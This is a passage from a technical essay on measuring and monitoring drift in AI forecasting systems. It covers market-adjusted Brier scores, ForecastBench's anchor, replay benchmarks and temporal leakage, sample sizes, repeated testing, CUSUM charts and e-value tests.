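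The published figure is on a different scale, the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

$$\text{Brier Index}=\left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)\times 100.$$

Perfect foresight scores 100, answering 50% every time scores 50, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0. A negative adjusted score has no square root, so the leaderboard first adds back an anchor $C$, the average difficulty of all resolved market questions:

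$$\text{published index}=\left(1-\sqrt{C+s}\right)\times 100$$

The anchor rose by about 37% in those four months, because the markets had done worse on the questions that resolved in the meantime.

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score, $s$ | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Anchor, $C$ | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| $C+s$ | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

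A chart of the index would have shown the superforecasters getting steadily worse, even though they had stopped forecasting two years earlier. Dominus calculated the earlier anchor by inverting the formula, assuming that the adjusted score was −0.0173 throughout. That assumption is nearly exact because only one more of the superforecasters' questions resolved in that period. For August, the calculated anchor also agrees with the average of the institute's published difficulty values.

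The rising anchor also made a real improvement look small. In April the best AI on market questions had an index of 75.8, and in August a newer system from Cassi AI had 76.6. In adjusted scores, the best AI went from 0.002 worse than the market to 0.022 better. With April's anchor, Cassi's new system would have had an index of about 81.5. The AI did overtake the superforecasters on this measure, but on the chart this would have seemed to happen mainly because they declined.

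Ratios between scores also change with the anchor. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, converted the two indices back to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded, correctly at the time, that the AI's error rate was about 50% larger. With August's anchor, the same two sets of forecasts would have scored 0.060 and 0.079, making the AI's error rate 33% larger.

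Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score itself. A developer who prefers an index can keep $C$ at its value on one chosen date. Storing the raw and reference penalties for every question also helps, because a change of scale can also look like drift. ForecastBench's leaderboard file contains Brier scores until 4 March 2026 and Brier Index values after that, under the same column names, so a program that read the whole file as one series would find an enormous jump.

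Taking the square root also turns a straight-line trend in Brier scores into a curve in the index. When Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated the same results on both scales, the projected date for AI to match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027. The square root also means that the index is not a proper score. For a single question, it equals the absolute error, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. This distortion is already slight with ten independent questions, and the leaderboard averages scores over hundreds before taking the root.

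### When difficulty changes the gap

Subtracting the market's penalty fully removes the effect of difficulty only if harder questions raise the forecaster's penalty and the market's by the same amount. Dominus tested this by regressing forecasters' penalties on the market's. If the adjustment were neutral, a rise of 0.10 in the market's penalty would go with a rise of 0.10 in the forecaster's. The actual rise was 0.067 (a pass-through of 0.674), so on questions where the market does badly, the average forecaster's penalty rises by about a third less than the market's.

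This can produce false drift. Suppose the same relation holds between whole periods, and the market's average penalty rises from 0.056 to 0.077, as ForecastBench's anchor did. An average forecaster's raw score would worsen by 0.014 and its adjusted score would improve by 0.007, even though the forecaster had not changed.

The regression probably exaggerates the effect, because a market's penalty on one question reflects luck as well as difficulty. If every question were a coin flip, and the market and a forecaster each deviated from 50% at random, the market's penalty would vary only by luck. The pass-through would be zero even though all the questions were equally hard.

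A second test avoids this problem by sorting questions by how far the market price was from 50%, which is known before the outcome. The average forecaster still did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%. The average forecaster's score relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the groups closest to and farthest from 50%, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. If a fifth of a system's questions moved from one of these groups to the other, the average forecaster's adjusted score would change by 0.007.

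The effect on the comparison with humans is tiny. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions moves their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179. One reason is that strong forecasters have a flatter profile, with a difference of only 0.013 between the extreme groups among the 90 entries that matched or beat the market. The superforecasters also had more questions than usual in the middle of the range and fewer near certainty, and these two departures nearly cancel. A company whose customers switch from near-certain questions to open ones can't count on the effect being this small, so it should compare periods separately within a few ranges of the market price.

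### Systems that copy the reference

On ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, forecasters receive a market price along with each market question. A system that just returns this price scores well with no forecasting ability of its own, and it will keep scoring well however much its language model deteriorates.

The price in the prompt is usually ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Over 3,175 resolved questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0843, against 0.0767 for the price on the due date. A forecaster that only copied the prompt price would therefore have had an index of 70.9 in August 2026, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries were at or below that level. Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the due-date price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest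 to beating the due-date price.

ForecastBench directly measures how much the price helps by running its own models on the same questions with and without it. Across 30 runs, the models' median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. Even with the price, they did worse than they would have by copying it.

Copying the market price also makes real changes in a model harder to see. GPT-4.5 returned the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues found that the best models' scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year when the models had the price, and by 0.036 a year when they had neither the price nor outside tools. A decline would presumably look smaller too. A developer whose system sees market prices can guard against this by regularly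 running it on some questions without the prices and tracking that score separately.

Close agreement with a market price isn't always a fault, and it doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters often agree. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and, if they differ a lot, lets a language model revise the forecast. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that a version with this step outperformed one without it by nearly 0.01 on the Brier score. Superforecasters also had the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. A user who wants the best probability has no reason to object to this step, but a user who wants to know whether the system adds anything to a freely available price needs the adjusted score.

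### Markets that change

Market prices are also an inconsistent benchmark, because the markets change. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) reports that combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading prediction markets, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, found that it then doubled again, mostly because of sports. Politics made up 90% of Kalshi's volume around the 2024 American election, before the site offered sports, but only 4% of its volume since July 2024.

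More trading doesn't necessarily make prices more accurate, especially on political questions if most of the new money goes to sports. If prices do become more accurate, an unchanged system will appear to decline when its score is adjusted for the market's. Suppose the system scores 0.100 in both years while the market improves from 0.100 to 0.085. The system's adjusted score worsens from zero to 0.015. Only the raw scores show that the change was in the market's score, and they don't rule out the possibility that the questions became easier for the market alone.

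AI trading could cause the opposite mistake. The Straits Times describes Kalshi and Polymarket as increasingly full of AI, and a co-founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen expects AI systems to dominate such sites soon. He has a commercial interest in that prediction, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the trading AI does. But if many traders rely on the same few language models as the system under test, they will share its blind spots. When the models all misread a new kind of event, the system and the market both get worse, the difference between their scores stays at zero, and the questions wrongly appear to have become harder.

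A reference can even include the system's own forecasts. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that FutureSearch trades on Kalshi where its AI disagrees with the price. Its portfolio was worth only about $100,000, too little to matter in most large markets, but in a small market such trades would pull the price towards the system's forecast, and the two would then be right or wrong together.

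Using several references reduces these risks. If a system falls behind Polymarket but not behind a panel of human forecasters who can't see its answers, the cause is more likely to be the market than the system.

### A human reference from 2024

The superforecasters' predictions are an unusually stable reference because nobody can revise them, but they cover only one set of questions, none of which the newest AI systems have answered. Good Judgment also objects that AI developers now know which databases the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters answered without that preparation. If developers have prepared, an AI's lead on dataset questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

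Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 exercise understated what superforecasters can do. By its account, they had to answer many questions in little time, with an average of about eight people per question. Its basic service uses at least 16, combines their forecasts with a structured method, and updates them as news arrives. These objections are sound even though Good Judgment sells such forecasts, but they don't show how much better a team working that way would have done.

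Good Judgment's evidence for a continuing human advantage is weaker. It cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to the system's explanation of its April 2026 forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100% and the market's probability was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast is little evidence of who is better.

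The Forecasting Research Institute had conceded the main point in its own caveats a week before *Not So Fast* was published, but it doesn't seem to have replied to the criticism that people worked alone. Good Judgment thinks that if the planned new superforecaster round kept the same design, it would only provide a new human baseline that would go out of date again. Even that would be useful for measuring drift, because new systems and humans would again share questions. A round every year would be better still, though the superforecasters may also change between rounds.

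### An unchanged control system

A control system is an old forecaster that a developer leaves alone and runs on every new question. If the current system's score worsens by 0.064 between two quarters and the control's worsens by 0.060, most of the change probably comes from the questions. The estimated change in the system itself is the difference between the two:

$$(0.186-0.122)-(0.210-0.150)=0.004$$

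This comparison assumes that the system's and the control's scores would have changed by the same amount if the system had stayed the same. Given the pass-through result, a very weak control is a poor match for a strong system, because harder questions may not affect them equally.

Metaculus's model leaderboard is the closest thing to a public control group. Metaculus gives major AI models the same questions with a standardised prompt (Metaculus, 2026), and in spring 2026 it ranked 65 of its own bots against one another. It has kept the prompt nearly constant since 2024. It made small changes in early 2025 so that the bots could answer numeric and multiple-choice questions, and later improved how they handle the limits of numeric ranges. Yes-or-no questions are therefore the safest to compare across the whole period.

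These bots help to explain why the o3 bot fell from second place in spring 2025 to outside the top 20 a year later. In spring 2026 it still ranked fourth among Metaculus's own 65 bots. It scored 8.5 and the leader, a GPT-5.1 bot, scored 11.3, with overlapping confidence intervals. Newer models with much the same prompt did little better than o3, so its fall in the full tournament must have come mostly from other developers building better systems around their models.

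The same pattern appears in Metaculus's bots as a group. The best of them finished fourth, sixth, first and second in four successive tournaments up to mid-2025, then tenth that autumn. In spring 2026 none made the top ten, and only the GPT-5.1 bot made the top 20. A control's rank shows how far the field has advanced, but a developer needs its raw scores to judge how hard the questions were.

A control can change even if its prompt stays the same. Metaculus's leading bots get their news from a search service called AskNews, which can change its sources or ranking at any time. A provider may also retire the model. A developer can avoid losing the model this way by running an open-weight model on their own computers, since its weights stay the same as long as they keep the files.

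A control can also hide the fault that a developer is looking for. In the second explanation of Quarter B, the search tool failed on half of the predictable questions. If the control used the same tool, its score would worsen too, and the developer would wrongly blame the questions. Subtracting one score from the other cancels any effect common to both systems, whether it comes from events in the world or from a shared supplier. A control with its own source of news would have exposed the fault.

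Even a model that is kept unchanged gets worse at forecasting as its training data gets older. If a control gets worse by 0.02 a year for this reason, a system that also gets worse by 0.02 will appear stable compared with it, and one that stays equally good will appear to improve. ForecastBench's one-year limit suggests replacing the control every year and running the old and new controls together for a few months so that their scores can be linked.

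### Replaying the past

Replay tests avoid waiting for new outcomes. The largest public example is FutureSearch's Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3), which has 1,907 resolved questions, 1,515 of them yes-or-no and 392 numeric. For each question, the company stored tens of thousands of web pages from before the outcome was known. A test runs as follows:

1. The system receives a question and a simulated date on which the question was still open.
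2. It searches the stored pages with a special search engine. The server refuses any document from after the simulated date, whatever the system asks for.
3. It gives a probability, or a distribution for a numeric question.
4. The score is available at once, because the outcome is already on file.

A forecast with a leading model costs about $1, so a full run costs around $2,000 and takes hours. The Hindustan Times notes that no human could take such a test, because people can't wipe their memories. The research group Epoch AI republishes the results and describes the main score as a weighted average of the Brier score and a similar score for numeric forecasts.

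The great advantage is that two versions of a system can answer exactly the same questions with exactly the same pages. FutureSearch therefore subtracts one version's penalty from the other's on each question and averages these paired differences. If penalties have the standard deviation $\sigma$ for both versions and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the standard error of the average difference over $n$ questions is

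$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

For Claude Opus 4.8 in two different harnesses, the correlation $\rho$ was 0.91. Comparing them on the same questions therefore reduces the error to 30% of what it would be on two separate sets of questions, where $\rho$ is zero. Getting the same reduction without pairing would take 11 times as many questions. FutureSearch's production system led the best single model, Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003 over 1,810 questions.

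Two versions can still differ in ways that the average paired difference does not show. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 did better with the second harness on 51% of questions but worse on average, because its worst misses with that harness were larger. A developer who only counted wins would have preferred the less accurate version.

FutureSearch says that rankings from replays track rankings on live questions. This is the most important evidence for using replays, but it comes from the company that built the test. At the time of writing, FutureSearch's bot was first of 163 in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament.

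A replay holds the world fixed along with the questions, so it can reveal only changes in the system. A developer who runs a replay after each update and also tracks live scores, adjusted where possible, can combine the two:

| Live score | Replay score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Unchanged | Harder questions, a change in the world, or a fault in the live search tool |
| Unchanged | Worse | The system has degraded, but easier questions hide it |
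| Worse | Worse | The system has degraded, and the questions may have become harder too |

Suppose polling leads no longer predict election results well because polls now miss many voters. A system that relies on polls would still do as well as before on every replay of elections from two years ago. A replay would also fail to reveal the broken search tool in Quarter B, because replays use their own search engine over stored pages instead of live search.

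### When the future leaks in

Many replay tests use an ordinary search engine, limited to results from before a certain date, rather than stored pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, searched for about 100 pages on each with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about later events.

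| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one page containing a major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

The leaks had four main sources. Some pages had been updated, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Old articles could have sidebars with new headlines. Some pages gave a false date, such as one that was labelled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Pages could also reveal an answer by what they left out. A reader could infer that America and Iran had not gone to war by 2024 from a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

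The researchers then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with leak-free pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks or the answer. The gain for a typical replay would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page gave away the answer and supplied the leaking pages without the harmless ones. The same model also rated the leaks and made the forecasts, so the two steps may share mistakes. Even so, the difference between the two scores is more than ten times FutureSearch's lead over the best single model.

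These leaks grow with time, which is their worst feature for anyone looking for drift. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. If a developer replays several years of questions on the same day, the leaks will help the system more on the older questions, so it will seem to have declined. If the developer replays one set of questions every few months, the system will tend to find more leaks each time, so it will seem to improve even if it hasn't changed.

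Storing pages prevents later updates to them, but information can still leak in if a search engine uses later knowledge to rank old pages, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. When they searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. El Lahib and colleagues note that the 2025 version of FutureSearch's benchmark stored its pages but still ordered them by live Google rankings.

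The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose someone in 2025 replays a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was No. A system that knows it is in a replay can work this out without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by keeping only questions that would have resolved by the test date whatever the answer.

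The model's own memory is the hardest leak to control. Developers usually pick questions from after the training cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues warn that stated cutoffs are only approximate. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a presidential meeting in November 2023 when a prompt told it that its cutoff was later. It may have guessed the date, since newspapers had already discussed the meeting in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the cutoff, or using only questions from after the model's release.

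Memory is a particular problem when a developer compares an old model with its replacement. The replacement usually has a later cutoff and may have read about the outcomes of questions that were still in the future for the old model. It can then win the replay even if it is the worse forecaster. A fair comparison needs questions that resolved after both cutoffs, so each new model with a later cutoff makes part of the replay set unusable. For related reasons, Metaculus does not accept replay results as conclusive evidence that a bot matches superforecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

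### Fitting the system to the test

A replay set also becomes less useful each time a developer uses it to choose between versions. FutureSearch's margin of 0.003 implies a standard error of about 0.0015. If a developer tries 20 new prompts that are just as good as the old one, and their errors are independent, the best-scoring prompt will appear better than the old one by about 0.003 on average. If the developer adopts it, that apparent gain will disappear on live questions, and the system will seem to have degraded from its replay score as soon as it went into use.

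Correlated questions make this worse. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that has to forecast American politics in 2025 as if it were 2023. It could treat an evenly matched presidential election as already decided and base all its other forecasts on that guess. It would then have an even chance of scoring very well or very badly. The election has the same outcome in every replay, so a developer who keeps the best-scoring version may end up with one that happened to guess the winner.

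The usual protection is to set some questions aside and never use them to choose a version. These should come from different events and preferably a later period, because a version that made a lucky bet on one election would also score well on other questions about that election. FutureSearch adds new questions as they resolve and treats live tournaments, which other people score, as the final test. Live tournaments again require waiting for outcomes, but by then the developer has only one or two versions left to test.

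## How much data an alarm needs, and how to test repeatedly

The number of outcomes needed to confirm a change depends on how large the change is, how much scores vary from question to question, and whether both versions answer the same questions. A rise of 0.01 in the Brier score is a useful benchmark because FutureSearch considers a lasting gap of that size between two systems substantial.

### The sample size for a change of 0.01

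Suppose a developer compares two versions of a system on the same $n$ questions. If the difference between their penalties on a single question has a standard deviation of $\sigma_D$, the average difference has a standard error of $\sigma_D/\sqrt n$. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

The test's power is the probability of an alarm when there is a real change, $\delta$. For a power of 80%, $\delta$ has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the alarm threshold, because a normally distributed result has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Therefore

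$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt n},\qquad n\approx 7.85\,\frac{\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}.$$

FutureSearch's margin of ±0.003 on 1,810 questions implies that $\sigma_D$ is $0.003\times\sqrt{1810}/1.96$, or about 0.065. Detecting a change of 0.01 then takes about 330 paired questions.

Two periods of a live track record have no questions in common, so nothing cancels. If single penalties have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the two averages has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$, and each period needs

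$$n\approx 2\times 7.85\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions. A typical $\sigma$ is 0.2 (for the forecasts of Quarter A it is 0.22), which gives about 6,300 questions in each period. A system with 200 resolved questions a quarter would need nearly eight years to fill one of them.

Subtracting a market's penalty from the system's also reduces the amount of data an alarm needs. If both penalties have a standard deviation of 0.2 and their correlation is 0.875, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the alarm needs a quarter as much data.

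| Rise in Brier score | Two versions, same questions | Two periods, raw scores | Two periods, market's penalty subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1,300 | 25,000 each | 6,300 each |
| 0.01 | 330 | 6,300 each | 1,600 each |
| 0.02 | 83 | 1,600 each | 390 each |

A test on raw scores from 200 questions in each of two quarters would catch a rise in score of 0.056 four times out of five, and smaller rises less often. The fall in quality from Quarter A to Quarter B was larger than that, at 0.064. A rise of 0.01 would trigger an alarm only 8% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected with no change, so the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence against drift of that size.

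Some differences are too small to detect in practice, even with replay tests. On about 1,900 questions, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by 0.0005, with a p-value of 0.85. Detecting a difference that small would take well over 100,000 paired questions.

### Correlated questions count for less

These sample sizes assume independent questions. Suppose instead that questions come in groups of $m$, and that the penalties of any two questions in a group have a correlation of $\rho$. The sum of the group's penalties then has a variance of $m\sigma^2[1+(m-1)\rho]$, where independent questions would give $m\sigma^2$. So $n$ questions are worth only

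$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A system might forecast 100 economic series at eight horizons each. If it misreads a series, it will probably be wrong at several horizons at once. With a correlation of 0.5 within each series, its 800 forecasts carry as much information as 178 independent ones.

A weak correlation among all the questions reduces the effective number of questions more than a strong one within small groups. If every pair of questions has a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because a pandemic or a market crash would affect them all slightly, 6,300 questions provide only as much information as 98 independent ones. The effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, here 100, however many questions the developer adds. Comparing two such periods would reliably detect only a rise of about 0.08 or more. Subtracting a reference forecast again helps, to the extent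 that the shock hurts the reference equally.

FutureSearch calculates its margins by bootstrapping over questions, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the list of questions and measuring how much the average varies. If many of the questions depend on the same events, the margin of ±0.003 is too narrow and 330 is too low. A developer can allow for this by sampling whole groups of related questions, if the log records which event each question depends on.

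### Looking more than once

A power calculation also assumes a single test on a date chosen beforehand, but few people wait until then to look at the results. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had interim analyses, most often every six months. Most had no rule for when to stop.

Each additional test of the accumulating data raises the probability of at least one false positive. Pocock calculated this probability for two equally good treatments when someone tests the data at the 5% level at equal intervals. The last column gives the stricter significance level for each test that keeps the overall probability at 5%.

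| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm | Level needed at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The chance of at least one false alarm is 37% after 100 looks, and a false alarm is certain if the looks continue indefinitely. The chance would rise faster if successive looks did not share most of their data. For example, a developer who tests each month's questions separately has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

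The correction can change whether a result counts as significant. Pocock applied it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, as if the researchers had planned five looks at the data. At the last look, the p-value was about 0.04, which is below the usual 5% threshold but above the 1.6% that the correction requires.

Repeated testing also raises the false-alarm rate in forecast comparisons. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters over 600 questions. When they tested at the 5% level after 150, 300, 450 and 600 questions and stopped at the first significant result, they wrongly found one forecaster better 12% of the time. Adding a power calculation does not solve the problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on website experiments, simulated users who stopped only if the result was significant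 and a sample-size calculator also indicated that they had enough data. Their false-alarm rate was still more than twice the nominal 5%.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that nobody can tell afterwards, from the data alone, whether a result came from a planned test or from the tenth of ten attempts. The log therefore has to include the dates of the checks as well as the forecasts.

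A public leaderboard encourages this kind of peeking. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary board, which ranks new entrants on dataset questions alone until they have enough history for the main board. Commentators announced that AI had caught up. By 13 April, after more questions had resolved, only one of the four was still above the median. Good Judgment attributed the brief lead to noise in a small sample.

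That is a plausible reading. A model as accurate as the superforecasters would rank above them about half the time, and anyone who checked often enough would see it move both above and below them. Four models from one company probably share many of their errors, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. But the April ranking was another look at a small sample, and it doesn't show that the three models were worse than the superforecasters. The questions that resolved in between may also have had longer horizons, which would change the ranking for reasons other than luck.

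Pocock's remedy requires a fixed number of looks. That suits a trial, which has an end, but a company that relies on a forecasting system wants to monitor it for as long as it is in use.

### The CUSUM chart

Factories have had a tool for open-ended monitoring since 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted it to surgery, where patients differ in risk much as questions differ in difficulty. After each operation, the chart adds a score $W_t$ to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

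$$X_t=\max(0,\;X_{t-1}+W_t)$$

It gives an alarm when $X_t$ reaches a control limit $h$. $X_t$ can't fall below zero, so a surgeon's good years can't build up credit that would hide a later run of deaths.

The score is a log-likelihood ratio. It compares the patient's predicted risk $p$ with the risk if the odds of death were $R$ times as high. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* gives it in a compact form, with $o=1$ for a death and $o=0$ for survival:

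$$W=o\ln R-\ln(1-p+Rp)$$

With $R=2$, a patient with a predicted risk of 2.5% adds 0.67 if they die and subtracts 0.024 if they survive. A patient with a predicted risk of 54% adds only 0.26 if they die and subtracts 0.43 if they survive.

Steiner and colleagues tried the chart on 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998. Without risk adjustment, it gave an alarm for an experienced surgeon who seemed to be losing too many patients, and in March 1995 it signalled that the trainees were unusually good. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the experienced surgeon had been taking harder cases and the trainees easier ones.

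A higher control limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. At a limit of 4.5, the chart would give a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or every nine years at this centre, and would take 215 patients on average to detect a doubling of the odds of death. A chart that added up observed minus expected deaths, with the same rate of false alarms, would take 485 patients.

For a forecasting system, the stated probability can play the part of the predicted risk. Suppose a developer wants to know if events given 0.9 have started to happen only 75% of the time. The odds drop from 9 to 3, so $R$ is one third. An event then scores −0.18 and a non-event 0.92. For forecasts below one half, the developer can swap Yes and No, so that the chart always looks for overconfidence. If the system gives 0.9 every time and the questions are independent, the average waits are:

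| Control limit $h$ | Forecasts until a false alarm | Forecasts until an alarm if only 75% happen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 380 | 27 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 37 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 49 |

Raising the limit by one roughly triples the time between false alarms and delays detection by only about ten forecasts, which is worthwhile for a large fault. Small faults take much longer to detect at any limit.

The analogy with surgery is imperfect because a forecasting system supplies its own probabilities, whereas a hospital gets its risks from a separate model. A system that starts forecasting the base rate for every question therefore does not set off this chart, because its forecasts remain calibrated. Detecting this loss of discrimination requires a chart of the system's scores, preferably with the market's penalty subtracted.

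Steiner and colleagues also run a second chart to detect improvement. If a system gets better and nobody updates the baseline, the first chart won't begin to register a decline until the system has lost all of that gain. They recommend that an independent expert examine the cases behind any alarm, because the chart can't identify the cause, and the fault may lie in the risk model. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, warn that pooling results over long periods before judging them can delay detection, which also applies to quarterly averages of Brier scores.

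### Betting against the forecaster

Another way to test repeatedly is to bet against the forecasts. Suppose a system says 0.9 and a sceptic thinks the true figure is 0.75. The sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and bets all of it on each question, at odds that would be fair if the system were right:

$$\text{event: capital}\times\frac{0.75}{0.9}=0.833,\qquad \text{non-event: capital}\times\frac{0.25}{0.1}=2.5$$

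If 0.9 is correct, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 0.833 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1, so the sceptic can't expect to gain. The capital is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis (here, that the forecasts are right) is true. A large capital means either that the sceptic has been very lucky or that the forecasts are wrong.

Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits how often luck can be the explanation. If $E_t$ is the sceptic's capital after $t$ questions and the system is right, then

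$$P\left(E_t\ge \frac1\alpha \text{ at any time } t\right)\le\alpha.$$

For $\alpha=0.05$ the threshold is 20. If a sceptic who stops as soon as the capital reaches 20 had more than a 5% chance of getting there, the expected capital would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The inequality holds at all times simultaneously, so the developer can check the result after each outcome, stop whenever the evidence seems sufficient, or carry on for another year.

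If the events really happen only 75% of the time, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

$$0.75\ln 0.833+0.25\ln 2.5=0.092$$

per forecast. Since ln 20 is 3.0, the capital reaches 20 after roughly 33 forecasts. For example, 24 events and 8 non-events bring it to 19, and one more non-event takes it to 48.

A test that lets you stop at any time has less power. When 45 of 60 events forecast at 0.9 happened, the exact binomial probability was 1 in 1,500, while the sceptic's capital would be 255. When 15 of 20 happened, the binomial probability was 1 in 23, just under 5%, but the capital would be only 6. In a simulation of school trials in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), an ordinary 5% test with 100 looks and no real effect gave a false positive in 37.6% of trials. A test based on e-values is safe to repeat, but it detected a real effect in only 48% of trials by 400 pupils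 per group, and in 92% by 1,000. For a fixed schedule of looks, a correction like Pocock's is a reasonable compromise.

The sceptic also has to choose a good alternative probability. If events given 0.9 happen 85% of the time, the forecasts are overconfident, but a sceptic who bets on 0.75 still loses money in the long run, because that bet gains only if the events happen less than 83.4% of the time. The sceptic can divide the starting capital between several alternatives, such as 0.85, 0.75 and 0.6, and add up the final amounts, since the average of several e-values is also an e-value. The sceptic can also learn the alternative from earlier outcomes. Both methods are valid as long as the sceptic places each bet before seeing its result.

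The method can fail when questions are correlated. Suppose the system gives 0.9 to five questions that all depend on one election, so that they succeed or fail together. If the forecasts are right, there is still a 10% chance that all five fail, and the sceptic who multiplies the five bets then has 98 times the starting capital. The expected multiplier is about 10, but the method requires it to be at most 1. Averaging the five bets solves this, because the average has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the correlation. The group then counts as a single question, which is appropriate here because all five outcomes are always the same.

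### Five years of evidence from weather stations

In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) used such bets to check forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rain at 22 German weather stations. The forecasts came from the European weather centre's ensemble and were statistically corrected using data up to 2008. The check covered 2009 to March 2014, nearly 1,900 days per station.

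These were numeric forecasts, so the researchers bet on the PIT, the forecast percentile at which each outcome fell. These percentiles should be evenly spread. The researchers estimated their actual distribution from earlier days and bet that the next percentile would follow it. They used the first year only to form an initial estimate.

The day-ahead wind forecasts at Schwerin were biased throughout the period, but the bias changed direction at about the end of 2011. The e-value was above ten million at that point. The sceptic kept betting on the old bias and lost everything the earlier bets had won, so the e-value was close to zero by the end of the period. The two biases also cancelled in the histogram of all the PIT values, which was nearly flat. Someone who looked only at the end would have concluded that the forecasts were fine.

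If the forecaster were calibrated, the probability of the e-value ever reaching ten million would be at most one in ten million, by Ville's inequality. The later collapse doesn't weaken that evidence. A falling e-value can mean that the forecasts have improved, or that the fault has changed and the bet no longer fits it.

The path of an e-value can also show when a fault occurs. On the island of Heligoland, evidence against the temperature forecasts usually built up only from January to June, when the forecasts were too low. They were fairly well calibrated for the rest of the year. At Mannheim, the e-value for rain forecasts two days ahead rose steadily to 100,000 because the forecasts were too narrow throughout.

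In simulations with 360 forecasts, these e-values detected faults about as often as established tests if the tester could stop when the e-value first crossed the threshold. They detected faults less often if the tester looked only at the final value.

### Comparing two forecasters as outcomes arrive

A developer can't use a calibration bet to tell whether a system has become less accurate than an unchanged control or a market. Henzi and Ziegel therefore bet on score differences. Suppose the current system gives an event a probability of 0.8 and the control gives it 0.6. Under the Brier score, the forecast nearer to the true probability does better in expectation, so the current system is at least as good if the true probability is 0.7 or more. A sceptic who suspects it is 0.65 multiplies the capital by 0.65/0.7 = 0.93 if the event happens and by 0.35/0.3 = 1.17 if it doesn't. The expected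 multiplier is exactly 1 if the true probability is 0.7, and lower if it is above 0.7.

The same idea works for a fall in the system's adjusted score. Let $D_t$ be its penalty minus the market's on question $t$, and $m$ the usual value. The multiplier

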